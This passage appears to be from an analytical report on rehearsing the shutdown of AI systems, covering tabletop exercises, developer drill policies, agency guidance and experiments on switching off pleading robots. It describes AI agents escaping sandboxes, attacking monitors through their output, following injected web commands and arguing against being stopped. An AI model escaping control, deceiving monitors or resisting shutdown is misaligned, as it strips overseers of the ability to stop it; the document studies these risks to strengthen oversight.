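In another RAND scenario, nothing has gone wrong yet. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which China starts a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have achieved it already and asks the US government for support. The players had to decide whether to hurry or to hold back.

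Players who thought falling behind China was the greater danger wanted to accelerate American development or impede China's. Those more worried about safety would consider giving up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players with the same briefing therefore disagreed about whether slowing down was desirable. A shutdown procedure cannot settle that kind of disagreement, and a group that first encounters it during an emergency will probably lose time.

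### When stopping the AI does not end the crisis

In the second turn of the European exercise, a rival to FlowGPT appeared that was just as capable and had few safeguards. It was an open-weight model, meaning its developer had published the weights and anyone could download and run a copy. In the first turn, officials could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but they no longer had that leverage. Someone could still stop a copy running on a particular machine, but nobody had the authority to stop them all. Proposals for protecting vulnerable systems included simulating attacks on them to find weak points, which would be worth doing whatever happened to the model.

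Shutting down a model also can't undo harm it has already caused outside the computer. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or to go after the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. That makes sense, because turning off the model might make the next virus harder to design but would not cure anybody.

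Sometimes the government may want to keep AI systems running. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) covers seven games in which China exploits Americans' anger about job losses and their fears about AI safety. The campaign escalates from online influence to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to work out who was behind events and decide how to respond quickly enough to be useful. Similar trouble had come up in Robot Insurgency, where the attackers were AI agents.

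### How often players slow down

In most of RAND's games, the players are officials reacting to somebody else's AI. The accounts of the games don't include how often players would have paused an AI system. Two other exercises are more relevant to that question because some of the players control the AI's development.

One public exercise is Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) described the roleplay behind it, in which players act out their roles realistically to see what future might follow from certain strategies. The designers hoped this would help identify critical decision points, educate the players and expose gaps in research. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), three facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Think tanks arranged seven of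 the games, university courses seven, AI companies four and insurance companies two. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

In the facilitators' experience, no team delayed deploying a system over an imminent safety concern. Teams rarely agreed to slow down, and they often broke the agreements they made. The facilitators still thought pausing often led to better outcomes.

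This is the closest thing to a public record of how often players stop, and it is not encouraging. The facilitators found their groups by word of mouth, mostly among people interested in AI strategy and AI risk. If anything, such people would probably pause more readily than others.

The result may not predict what these people would do in a real emergency. Someone playing the head of an AI company may press on because she thinks, perhaps correctly, that a real one would, even if she would be willing to stop a system herself. The better outcomes after a pause also depend partly on the rules, because designers have to decide how dangerous deployment is and what disadvantages a delay brings. The pattern is also based on the three facilitators' impressions, collected in a structured interview. The facilitators announced a survey of the players, but it does not seem to have appeared.

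The second is the tabletop exercise of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that in April 2025 published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of accelerating AI progress. On its *About Us* page, the nonprofit offers to run the exercise for others or let them run it themselves. SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, says more than 200 people have taken part, including experts and policymakers.

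A Montreal group's listing for an *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* describes a game that begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has built an AI that can work like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. The roles include the US government, China, the press, and the AI company's leadership and safety team. Having separate roles within the company is useful for anyone interested in stopping an AI, because it gives the safety team a reason to object and the leadership a reason to carry on.

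Someone also has to play the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes taking that role in 30-minute rounds that each represent a few months. He says the aim is to help players understand the dynamics of rapid AI development so that they can navigate them better if it happens. He admits that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than his. Players who contain a human pretending to be an AI could easily become overconfident.

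The AI Futures Project does not seem to have published how often players slowed or stopped development. Such a count would need careful interpretation because the starting point varies between games. At least one version assumed an American government that leads an international agreement to pause, which makes a slowdown far more likely. Facilitators also have to rule quickly on plans that nobody foresaw, so whether a pause succeeds can depend on one person's judgement.

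### Bringing in the companies, and other governments

In most of these games, people imagine how AI companies would behave, but CISA invited the companies themselves. In 2024 it held what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents, at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from government agencies and from companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft spent four hours working through how their organisations would share information and cooperate during a simulated security incident involving an AI-enabled system.

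That could matter a good deal in a real shutdown, since an agency that notices an AI agent misbehaving may need to reach the company running it within minutes. The main objectives CISA lists for its two exercises cover information sharing, companies' response procedures and weaknesses in existing plans, but not ordering or carrying out a halt.

The day after the first exercise, CISA published approving comments from ten company representatives. An FBI official described the exercise as part of an effort to make everyone better prepared. Cranium's chief executive looked forward to "the insights we will gain", which suggests that he may have supplied his comment before the exercise. Such comments show that companies were glad to be associated with the event, but they aren't evidence that anyone learned something from it.

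CISA's better claim rests on the playbook it developed and tested through these exercises. Such an exercise can succeed even if the participants learn nothing, because CISA can rewrite any procedure that confuses them. CISA's summary of the series does not list the changes that the testing led to, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it helped. CISA has also released the scenarios, which other organisers can use.

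Cooperation between countries is harder to rehearse. All four Robot Insurgency groups thought they would need to work with other countries, including China, against rogue agents. They wanted to set up a back channel with the Chinese government beforehand, so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. The European officials found that international negotiations moved too slowly once the crisis started.

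A joint exercise would be an obvious way to build that familiarity. Rich Girven of RAND suggests that foreign counterparts could use his institute's games to test their assumptions and find blind spots. CISA's series did include international participants, but American and Chinese officials do not appear to have worked through a loss of control together in any of these exercises. When an American plays China, the group learns what Americans expect China to do, but not whether Chinese officials would believe a warning that an American AI had escaped or would suspect a trick.

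### What organisers claim, and what they recorded

In RAND's after-action reports, Smith and colleagues set out to identify the information and capabilities players wanted and the playbooks that needed to be written. Notetakers recorded the discussions and analysts looked for recurring points, which were suitable methods for this limited purpose. The reports were not meant to show that players improved, so it would be unfair to call the games failed training.

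RAND makes larger claims for the series elsewhere. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, an average of 13 or 14 players per two-hour run. He describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness" and writes that the games are beginning to show how decision quality changes as technology speeds up. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* refers to hundreds of simulations and claims that they help participants refine their decisions in a crisis and improve readiness.

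These claims are about people improving, which notes on their discussions cannot show. Smith and colleagues describe no score for the quality of a decision. The closest they come is at the end of the second turn, when the facilitator asks players to reconsider their first-turn recommendations. By then the players have learned who carried out the attack, so they may change their minds only because they have new information.

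*Rehearsing the Future*, a forum post in favour of tabletop exercises, says they build "muscle memory". The phrase suggests an action repeated until it takes no thought. Someone who plays the Secretary of State for two hours doesn't repeat any action in that way, and certainly doesn't practise revoking an agent's access.

None of these organisers appears to have published questionnaire results or a comparison of participants before and after an exercise. Even the evidence of participants' reactions, the lowest of Kirkpatrick's levels, therefore comes from a few people who chose to comment. The table lists the main claims beside the records that organisers or players have made public.

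| Exercise | Claimed benefit | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency (Smith and colleagues) | Identifies the information, capabilities and plans that players would need | Findings from notes on four discussions |
| RAND's three other American scenarios | The same, and RAND also claims that its games advance readiness | Findings from 23 discussions |
| European exercises (Shamir and colleagues) | Help senior officials deal with AI risks in practical terms | Themes and priorities from three discussions |
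| CISA's two exercises | Better preparation and cooperation, and a tested playbook | Participants' comments and a summary of the series |
| Institute for Security and Technology's simulation | Gives participants a starting point for thinking about future crises | One attendee's remark and the organisers' conclusions |
| AI Futures Project's exercise | Helps players understand and navigate rapid AI development | Individual players' accounts, with no known tally of pauses |
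| Intelligence Rising | Educates players and identifies critical decisions | Three facilitators' impressions of 43 games |

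## What do AI developers rehearse, and what are they asked to rehearse?

Most public exercises are set in a cabinet room, but in a real emergency the first people able to stop an AI agent would usually work for the company running it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to rehearse for emergencies. Neither has published much about what happens in its exercises, so the evidence is mainly company policies, a short statement to a reporter and government advice. All of it is specific to AI, but it consists of promises and recommendations, which can't show how well anyone would perform.

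### Promises to hold drills

OpenAI promised to run "safety drills" in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a December 2023 policy for handling catastrophic risks from its models. The company wanted to have default responses ready for fast-moving emergencies. It also hoped the drills would build "muscle memory" and test the organisation against the pressures of its own business and culture.

Testing against business pressure is a good aim, because a company with a working off switch may still be reluctant to use it in the week of a product launch. The drill has to use a scenario in which stopping the system would lose the company money.

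OpenAI's commitment was fairly loose. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that weighs evidence about risks, was to call for drills at a "recommended minimum" of once a year. The company's leadership made the final decision on the group's recommendations about drills, and the board could overrule it. OpenAI did not specify who would take part or require any drill to include stopping a model. It promised independent audits of its model evaluations but not of the drills.

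Yearly drills also seem too infrequent to make anything automatic. The advisory group's membership was due to rotate yearly, so a member who was not reappointed might take part in only one drill.

Anthropic was more specific about what it would rehearse. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, the company promised to write procedures for three kinds of incident and to run exercises to make sure it was ready for them. The three were having to pause training because a model had reached a capability threshold, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) or other vulnerability in a released model. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so the 2024 wording may not describe its current practice.

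### Whose decision would a drill test?

OpenAI's 2023 framework also described how the company would make an urgent decision, which suggests what a drill there might have tested. The Preparedness team, which monitored the risks, could ask the advisory group to handle a report urgently. The group's chair would work with the leadership on an immediate response. By default, the chief executive or a designee made the decision, and the board could reverse it.

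None of these steps had a time limit. The leadership could act without the advisory group, so a slow response from the group could not block a quick stop. But the team that spotted the danger could only ask for a decision. A drill on a Saturday night would show whether anyone knew who the designated person was and whether that person answered the phone.

OpenAI also told the advisory group to recommend the most targeted and least disruptive measures that safety allowed, and to recommend pausing only as a last resort. That is reasonable when an evaluation gives a worrying result and the company has days to think. But when agents are already breaking into somebody's network, trying narrower measures first could use up the time staff need to stop them. A company should probably rehearse both situations so that its staff learn when to pause immediately.

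In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suggested requiring four groups to sign off on risky decisions and giving each a "big red button" to halt things in an emergency until there had been time to consider them properly. He compared this with the Challenger space shuttle launch, where engineers could advise but had no veto. More buttons would mean more false alarms, each of which would interrupt work. How much that matters depends on how quickly the company can resume after a mistaken halt, which it could measure in a live drill.

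OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for the company to halt further development if a model reaches the "Critical" capability level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level in cybersecurity by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

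The ability to resist shutdown has no such threshold in the 2025 version. In 2023 it came under "model autonomy", one of OpenAI's tracked risk categories. The company later moved it to a list of research topics because it thought it did not yet understand the threat well enough. Evidence that a model could resist shutdown might lead OpenAI to start tracking that ability again, but would not by itself trigger a halt.

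Halting a model in response to an evaluation also differs from an emergency stop. The model is being tested, people can check the result, and the main question is whether to continue developing it. A group that has rehearsed this decision has practised weighing evidence, but may never have tried to find and stop agents that are already running.

### Planning for the day after

In October 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. That sounds like a tabletop exercise, but it is unclear from the statement how often these exercises take place, whether anyone in them has ordered a shutdown, or what the company changed afterwards.

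The spokesperson was responding to a report about a different kind of planning. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* reports, citing Axios, that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately discussing how the public and politicians would react to an AI disaster, such as a cyberattack that disrupts banking, internet access, electricity or water. The cause might be a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test, or a criminal finding a new way to misuse an available model.

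Most of the questions in the report are about what happens after the damage. The companies reportedly do not expect new regulation to pass under current conditions, but want to influence the laws that politicians would consider after a disaster. Tom's Hardware adds that the planners have considered how to educate Congress after a major incident. Its headline describes companies running scenarios of "a runaway AI wreaking havoc", which could give the impression that executives are practising how to stop one.

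An executive could prepare thoroughly for a congressional hearing without learning who can revoke an agent's accounts. Planning for the aftermath might still help a little with the decision to stop, because someone who has imagined the public's anger after a disaster may find it easier to accept the losses from an early shutdown. The reporting doesn't show whether it has helped.

Axios was reporting on executives' private planning, so its reporting doesn't show that the companies rehearse only the politics. Engineers may hold shutdown drills that no journalist has heard about. Companies have decent reasons to keep the details private, since a full account of a failed drill would reveal weak controls to attackers. A developer could still publish how often it holds drills and whether any of them involved stopping running agents. Without at least that information, outsiders can't tell whether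 the developer has a serious programme or just holds a discussion once a year.

### What the American agencies recommend

The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 mention drills. National Law Review's summary lists them under preparation, along with channels for outsiders to report problems and independent external auditors. The summary gives no frequency, participants or scenario for the drills. The agencies give more detail about the controls and decisions that a good drill would have to test.

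The agencies advise operators to design controls on the assumption that AI agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in them. An exercise in which every control works as documented would therefore leave out the case the agencies consider normal. An organiser could have one control fail without warning and time how long participants take to notice.

According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies also recommend shutdown policies for unintended activity by agents, failures of the controls, and monitors that go down or show signs of tampering. Monitor outages are awkward because somebody has to stop useful work by agents that may be doing nothing wrong, only because nobody can see it. A facilitator can rehearse this with a single inject, in which the monitoring feed for 40 agents goes blank ten minutes before they finish a job. Participants would need to know how long an outage may last before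 they must stop the agents, and whether anyone may grant an exception.

It is less clear who may order a stop. Automatic shutdown comes first and senior leaders approve any restart, but neither National Law Review nor The Vanguard USA mentions giving a named person authority to stop the system. Requiring more approval for a restart than for a stop makes sense, since restarting by mistake can let the harm continue, while a mistaken stop usually wastes time. But automatic shutdown works only for problems the monitors detect, so an engineer who notices one that the monitors missed still needs to know whether she may stop the system herself.

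The people investigating an incident also need facts from a source they can trust. The agencies recommend that humans verify the key facts and that models from outside the original model's family cross-check them. A related model might share the same faults, so its agreement would be weak evidence. The agencies also warn that the agents' output may contain attacks on the monitors. In an exercise, participants might receive a reassuring summary written by the same model as the agents, and the scribe could record whether anyone asks where it came from.

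A capable agent might do something harmful during a live drill. The agencies want operators to attack their own controls, using both humans and AI systems, before relying on those controls. They advise using AI systems for these attacks only where an agent that went beyond its task could not harm critical systems. The same limit would be sensible for a stand-down drill.

### Practising the restart

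Before restarting, operators should rebuild from verified copies of the model's weights and the software around it. They should patch or report the vulnerabilities the agent exploited, and record the decision to restart and the remaining risk. The agencies also want evidence that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, which an operator can get by replaying the agent's recorded actions.

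Replaying the recording past the repaired monitors shows only that they would catch that sequence of actions, and the agent might take another route next time. ExecutiveGov reports from the NIST workshop on AI incidents that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Leaders who have to approve a restart should probably practise asking whether an engineer has tested the monitors only against the recorded actions or also against other routes.

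Restarting is harder still when the incident happened during training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards actions that earned high scores. If a model got a high score by breaking out of its sandbox, continuing to train it with that score could teach it to do so again. Punishing the escape could teach the model only to avoid being seen. The agencies therefore recommend "training-safe recovery", meaning procedures that neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. An exercise about restarting a training run needs someone present who understands this problem.

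The practices thus contain a good deal that people could rehearse, although much of it needs a live test as well as a discussion.

| Recommended practice | What a group can settle in discussion | What needs a live test |
|---|---|---|
| Have a shutdown policy for monitor outages | How long an outage may last before agents must stop | Whether a dead monitor sets off the shutdown |
| Pause similar agents | Which agents count as similar | Whether staff can find and pause all of them |
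| Revoke credentials | Who revokes them and who contacts outside firms | Whether the old credentials still work |
| Cross-check the facts | Which people and models will do the checking | Whether they can reconstruct events from the logs |
| Restart only when leaders accept the risk | What evidence the leaders need | Whether the repaired controls catch the replayed incident |

### Incidents that a developer's own drill might miss

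The agencies' definition of a control incident excludes some agents that people would urgently need to stop. It covers only "uninstructed" actions, and National Law Review explains that instructions from an attacker count as instructions. An agent that obeys hidden commands on a web page therefore falls outside the definition. This distinction may be useful for classifying incidents afterwards, but the staff on shift will not know at first whether an attacker is involved. If a company built its drills strictly around the definition, they would leave out agents following an attacker's instructions.

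The definition of a near-miss is more helpful for organisers. It covers events that posed an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one. The agencies invite developers to report near-misses as well as incidents. If developers do so and the agencies share the lessons, other companies could base scenarios on real near-misses.

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but many of the people affected by an incident work elsewhere. The Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar estimates that about half of the incidents disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party. He notes that under one practice, developers revoke only the credentials they control. If an agent has obtained a login to another company's service, that company has to cancel it, so the developer could complete its whole procedure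 and still leave a working login behind.

He sells security services, so he has an interest in persuading companies that they are exposed, but his argument about credentials still holds. It is a reason for a developer to invite at least one outside company to its drills. The agencies recommend notifying affected parties and sharing timelines and transcripts with their responders. An exercise could test this by having the developer's staff find the right contact at a customer and persuade them to revoke an account. The customer may reasonably want proof that the caller is genuine.

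Companies that buy AI systems depend on outsiders too. Attendees at the May 2026 NIST workshop, which drew more than 400 people, pointed out that model providers, cloud companies and resellers may control the records and the means of fixing a problem. According to ExecutiveGov, they wanted contracts with notification clauses, audit rights and commitments to supply evidence. A buyer could test such a clause by asking its vendor for logs during an exercise and timing the reply.

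NIST's report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, treats tabletop exercises mainly as a way to improve guidance. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to form a community of organisations interested in AI incidents, which could use exercises and discussions to find the most important gaps, much as CISA did for its playbook. NIST is also considering a new part of its main incident-response guide to cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions by AI systems. NIST has set no deadlines, so developers may wait some time for detailed official advice on what to rehearse.

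Rehearsing for a control incident may not prepare a developer for the worst cases. A single unauthorised message to an outsider could count as a control incident if it was significant enough, and the developer's main task would then be to stop its own agents and warn the people affected. Somani and colleagues, who recommend regular exercises for developers, are concerned with the more serious problem of loss of control. If copies of the system were running on computers the developer does not control, it would need governments and other companies to act, and a drill among its own staff cannot test whether they would.

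### Rules about stopping a system

The October practices are voluntary, but developers may come under pressure to follow them. The lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. An insurer could then ask whether a developer holds drills, and the developer might be able to tick "yes" after an hour's discussion once a year. It would be more useful to ask when the developer last stopped a group of running agents and how it confirmed that they had stopped.

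The same lawyers advise companies to have a lawyer direct incident investigations and after-action reports where appropriate, to protect legal privilege (the right to keep certain communications out of a lawsuit). Their advice concerns real incidents, but a cautious company might treat its exercise reports the same way. Engineers need a blunt account of what went wrong, and they will not get one if only the legal department can read the reports.

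Proposals in Congress have mostly concerned what happens after an incident. One Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. Senator Edward Markey has proposed a five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI, ExecutiveGov reports. Some in both parties also support requiring a kill switch on advanced AI systems, though NDTV notes that experts have questioned whether shutting down all AI systems would be practical. Even with such a requirement, people would still need to know when to use the switch.

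European law goes further on the ability to stop a system. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require providers to design those systems so that the people overseeing them can halt them in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. The requirement is of little help with an agent that escapes during a developer's own training run, because the act largely exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market.

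Article 26 comes closer to requiring practice. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An overseer who needs approval from three managers before pressing the stop button would arguably lack that authority. But the article does not specify an exercise. A company might try to meet the training requirement with a slide presentation, and the employee authorised to press the button could then have never used it.

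## Why might someone hesitate to stop an AI system?

An employee with a stop button and the authority to press it may still not press it in time. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a death on an escalator that almost nothing prevented people from stopping. Early one morning in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of a station escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly, but none pressed the marked button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

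Pressing that button took no expertise or permission. Such cases are rare. Perez cites research in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. Stopping an AI agent is harder in most respects, because the danger is less visible and stopping it may cost a lot of money.

Most experiments on this kind of hesitation take place in robotics laboratories, where students switch off small robots and nothing serious depends on it. We can learn something from them about how people first react to a machine that talks, but much less about how an engineer decides whether to interrupt a customer's job.

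### Switching off a robot that pleads

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues measured how long people took to switch off the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. Each participant first spent eight minutes solving a code-breaking game with it. The robot made either clever or poor suggestions, and it either asked politely to make them or insisted that it was its turn. Participants had read that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter gave the order to switch it off over a walkie-talkie, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial.

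People took an average of 34.5 seconds to switch off the robot when it was clever and agreeable, and 11.8 seconds when it was neither. They averaged 15.3 seconds when it was clever but disagreeable and 17.7 seconds when it was agreeable but not clever. Turning the dial took under two seconds, so nearly all the delay came before anyone touched it. But everyone did switch the robot off. The analysis included only 38 of the 49 participants, with eight in the slowest group, and Bartneck and colleagues urge great care with the results.

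*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) included a comparison that experiment lacked, a robot that did not object to being switched off. The 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that either chatted and joked or stuck to the task. A voice over the loudspeakers then told them they could switch it off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot responded that it was scared and asked them not to.

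Thirteen of the 43 people who heard a robot object to being switched off left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection. Those who tried to switch it off waited 10.0 seconds if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it hadn't.

Whether the robot was sociable or task-focused made no significant difference to how many people left it on. After an objection, people waited 14.4 seconds before switching off the task-focused robot and 6.2 seconds before switching off the sociable one, although the researchers had expected the sociable robot to be harder to switch off. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional plea clashed with people's impression of the task-focused robot as businesslike. If so, some of the delay came from surprise rather than affection.

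The closest thing to a replication is *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, by Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024). Before the task, they told 106 students to turn the Nao robot off at the end. When the time came, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five students didn't turn it off, though this figure includes people who told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter then assured them that it was safe and, according to the published procedure, they turned it off.

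| Experiment | What participants heard | Left the robot on | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | An order, then a plea | 0 of 38 | 11.8 to 34.5 seconds |
| Horstmann and colleagues, silent robot | Permission | 1 of 42 | 4.7 seconds |
| Horstmann and colleagues, objecting robot | Permission, then an objection | 13 of 43 | 10.0 seconds |
| Őrsi and colleagues | An instruction before the task, then a plea after it | 35 of 106 | 19.6 seconds |

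The teams timed different things, so the delays aren't strictly comparable. About a third of people refused to stop the robot in the two later experiments, but nobody refused in the first. Getting a direct order moments before they had to act may have made Bartneck's participants more willing to do it. This is only a guess, because the teams also used different robots and counted refusals differently.

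Őrsi's participants left the robot on at similar rates whether they supervised it (10 of 35) or worked with it as equals (13 of 38). Among those who rejected its plea, supervisors did so faster. People who reported more tension were more likely to leave the robot on, but they answered the questionnaire afterwards, so the tension may have come from the decision.

Timing how long someone hesitates doesn't show why they hesitated. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, interviewed 65 people after telling them to hit a humanoid robot and stopping them before the blow. Sixteen felt some connection with the robot, but 30 had needed time to take in the instruction, 25 had worried about the cost of the robot and 13 had been confused about what the experimenter expected. These other reasons probably matter more in an AI emergency, because an engineer is unlikely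 to pity an agent that is copying files but could easily be confused or worried about the cost.

People can react socially to a machine that has no face. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students switch off an industrial robot arm. When its motors cut out all at once, as they normally do, most of the students who saw this described the arm as if it had died. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone hesitated.

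There is even less evidence about chatbots and AI agents. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people will shut down or overrule a conversational AI that argues against their doing so. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) is about how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye, and closing a chat is a much smaller step than shutting a system down. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examines how people make sense of losing a companion when it is discontinued. Many of them think of the companion as separate from the platform that runs it. Both papers concern private attachments, which an operations team may not have.

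Unlike the scripted robots, a current AI agent could also give a good reason not to stop it. It might warn, perhaps correctly, that stopping halfway through an update will corrupt a customer's records. Organisers could easily rehearse this by having the facilitator read out the agent's argument as an inject.

### Trusting a system that seems to work

People can also fail to stop a system because they see no reason to. Researchers call it over-reliance when people trust an automated system more than its performance justifies. In the best-known experiment on over-reliance in an emergency, from 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people through a building, then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Following a guide in an unfamiliar building can be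 reasonable, and nobody in the experiment had the job of stopping the robot, but its recent failure did surprisingly little to deter them.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes contained a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily identified faulty code when a check failed, but they often overlooked defects the checks had missed, while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread visible evidence of the defect.

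The team had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they didn't go through much of what the agent was doing "unless it is not working". Another had checked carefully at first but stopped doing so once the system proved reliable.

This evidence applies fairly well here, because engineers do supervise coding agents this way. However, the faults were bugs rather than misbehaviour, and an engineer watching for a break-in might be more suspicious. To help people practise overcoming over-reliance, the organisers of a live drill could hide a harmless but suspicious-looking action among hundreds of normal ones, with every check still passing.

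### How sure does one need to be?

Some hesitation is sensible, because a needless stop costs something. A simple calculation shows how much evidence a person should wait for.

Let *p* be the probability that an agent will do serious harm unless somebody stops it. *F* is the cost of an unnecessary stop, such as lost work and angry customers. *M* is the cost of failing to make a necessary one, beyond what the stop itself would have cost. Stopping turns out to be unnecessary with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. The expected cost of carrying on is *pM*. Stopping is therefore the cheaper choice when

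*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *M*) > *F*, so the rule is to stop when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

Suppose an unnecessary stop costs $2 million and failing to make a necessary one costs $50 million. Stopping then has the lower expected cost whenever the probability that a stop is needed exceeds 2/52, or about 4%, so someone who waits until she is fairly sure waits far too long.

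Of the stops made right at the rule's threshold, 25 out of 26 would be unnecessary. Each would have been the right decision at the time, but a boss who looks only at outcomes would see an employee who keeps interrupting work for nothing, so employees in such a company can reasonably fear blame.

Suppose a manager bears the whole cost of an unnecessary stop, because he misses his deadline, but only a tenth of the cost of failing to stop, because most of the harm falls on other people. For him *M* is $5 million, and his threshold is 2/7, or about 29%. If *p* is 20%, the total expected cost is $10 million if he carries on and $1.6 million if he stops. His own expected cost is $1 million if he carries on and $1.6 million if he stops. So he will wait, even if his arithmetic is correct. If he bore none of the harm, his threshold would be 100%.

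The numbers in a real incident would be much vaguer. Nobody can tell a 3% risk from a 6% risk in the middle of the night, and there may be no good estimate of *M*. The rule also assumes that stopping the agent would prevent all the harm. If it would prevent only half, the threshold in the example rises to 2/27, or about 7%. And the rule compares stopping now with never stopping, but people can often spend a few minutes checking first, which is worthwhile if the agent can't do much damage in the meantime.

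A company can lower the threshold by making its stops more precise. Pausing one agent for $200,000 instead of all of them for $2 million would be justified at a probability of about 0.4%, if it prevented the same harm. As an example of an imprecise stop, Perez cites Anthropic's response to a June 2026 US government order to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

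### What practice could change

Practice should help most with unfamiliarity. Of the 71 people who tried to switch the robot off in the experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, 35 needed more than one attempt, and 11 participants needed help from the experimenter. They only had to hold down a button that somebody had shown them earlier. Revoking an agent's access to a dozen services is much harder, and an engineer would do better to learn it before an emergency.

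People may also hesitate because they don't know who has the authority to stop the system. Exercises can reduce this delay, mainly by exposing the confusion, as in the invented exercise with 300 coding agents. It is less certain how much naming someone would help, since a clear chain of command does little for a company that has no means of stopping its agents. In Perez's incident analysis, which relied on two language models to classify the cases, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, but mostly technical for agentic systems.

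Fear of blame depends partly on practice and partly on incentives. A chief executive may reassure staff by joining an exercise and praising someone for a stop that proved unnecessary. But if the company then punishes the first false alarm outside an exercise, staff will expect to be blamed despite that praise.

An exercise can't fix bad incentives. The manager with the 29% threshold could rehearse every month and still wait, perhaps with more confidence. The company would have to make him answerable for the harm, or give the authority to stop the system to someone who isn't responsible for the deadline. Exercises also can't supply missing information, so teaching people to ask for the logs doesn't help if nobody kept any.

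Some stops come late for reasons other than hesitation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies the ways people's dealings with agents go wrong, includes cases where a person can see the failure but has no real chance to intervene before the action takes effect, and cases where a person tries to stop the agent but fails to restore human control. A quicker or braver operator would make no difference in the first kind of case and little difference in the second.

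### Could drills make people stop too readily?

People who have practised on invented disasters may start to see disasters where there are none. No study seems to have tested this for AI systems, but the worry is reasonable. Suppose that, with the same costs as before, staff stop agents whenever the risk reaches 1%. Each stop then has an expected cost of $1.98 million, against $0.5 million for carrying on. Across a hundred such alarms, stopping would cost an expected $198 million and avoid an expected $50 million of harm. Managers would probably take away the staff's authority to stop agents long before then.

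The danger is greater where stopping can itself hurt people. Perez points out that even stopping an escalator unnecessarily can injure riders. If an AI system were helping to run a hospital or a water supply, *F* might be as large as *M*, which would make the threshold 50%.

This is a reason to improve the scenarios more than to run fewer drills. Including false alarms is a start, but organisers could also vary how much harm a stop would cause, so that the same warning justifies stopping a marketing agent but not one that schedules ambulances. The scribe would then record needless stops as well as late ones.

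## Do exercises reduce anxiety, and do calmer people perform better?

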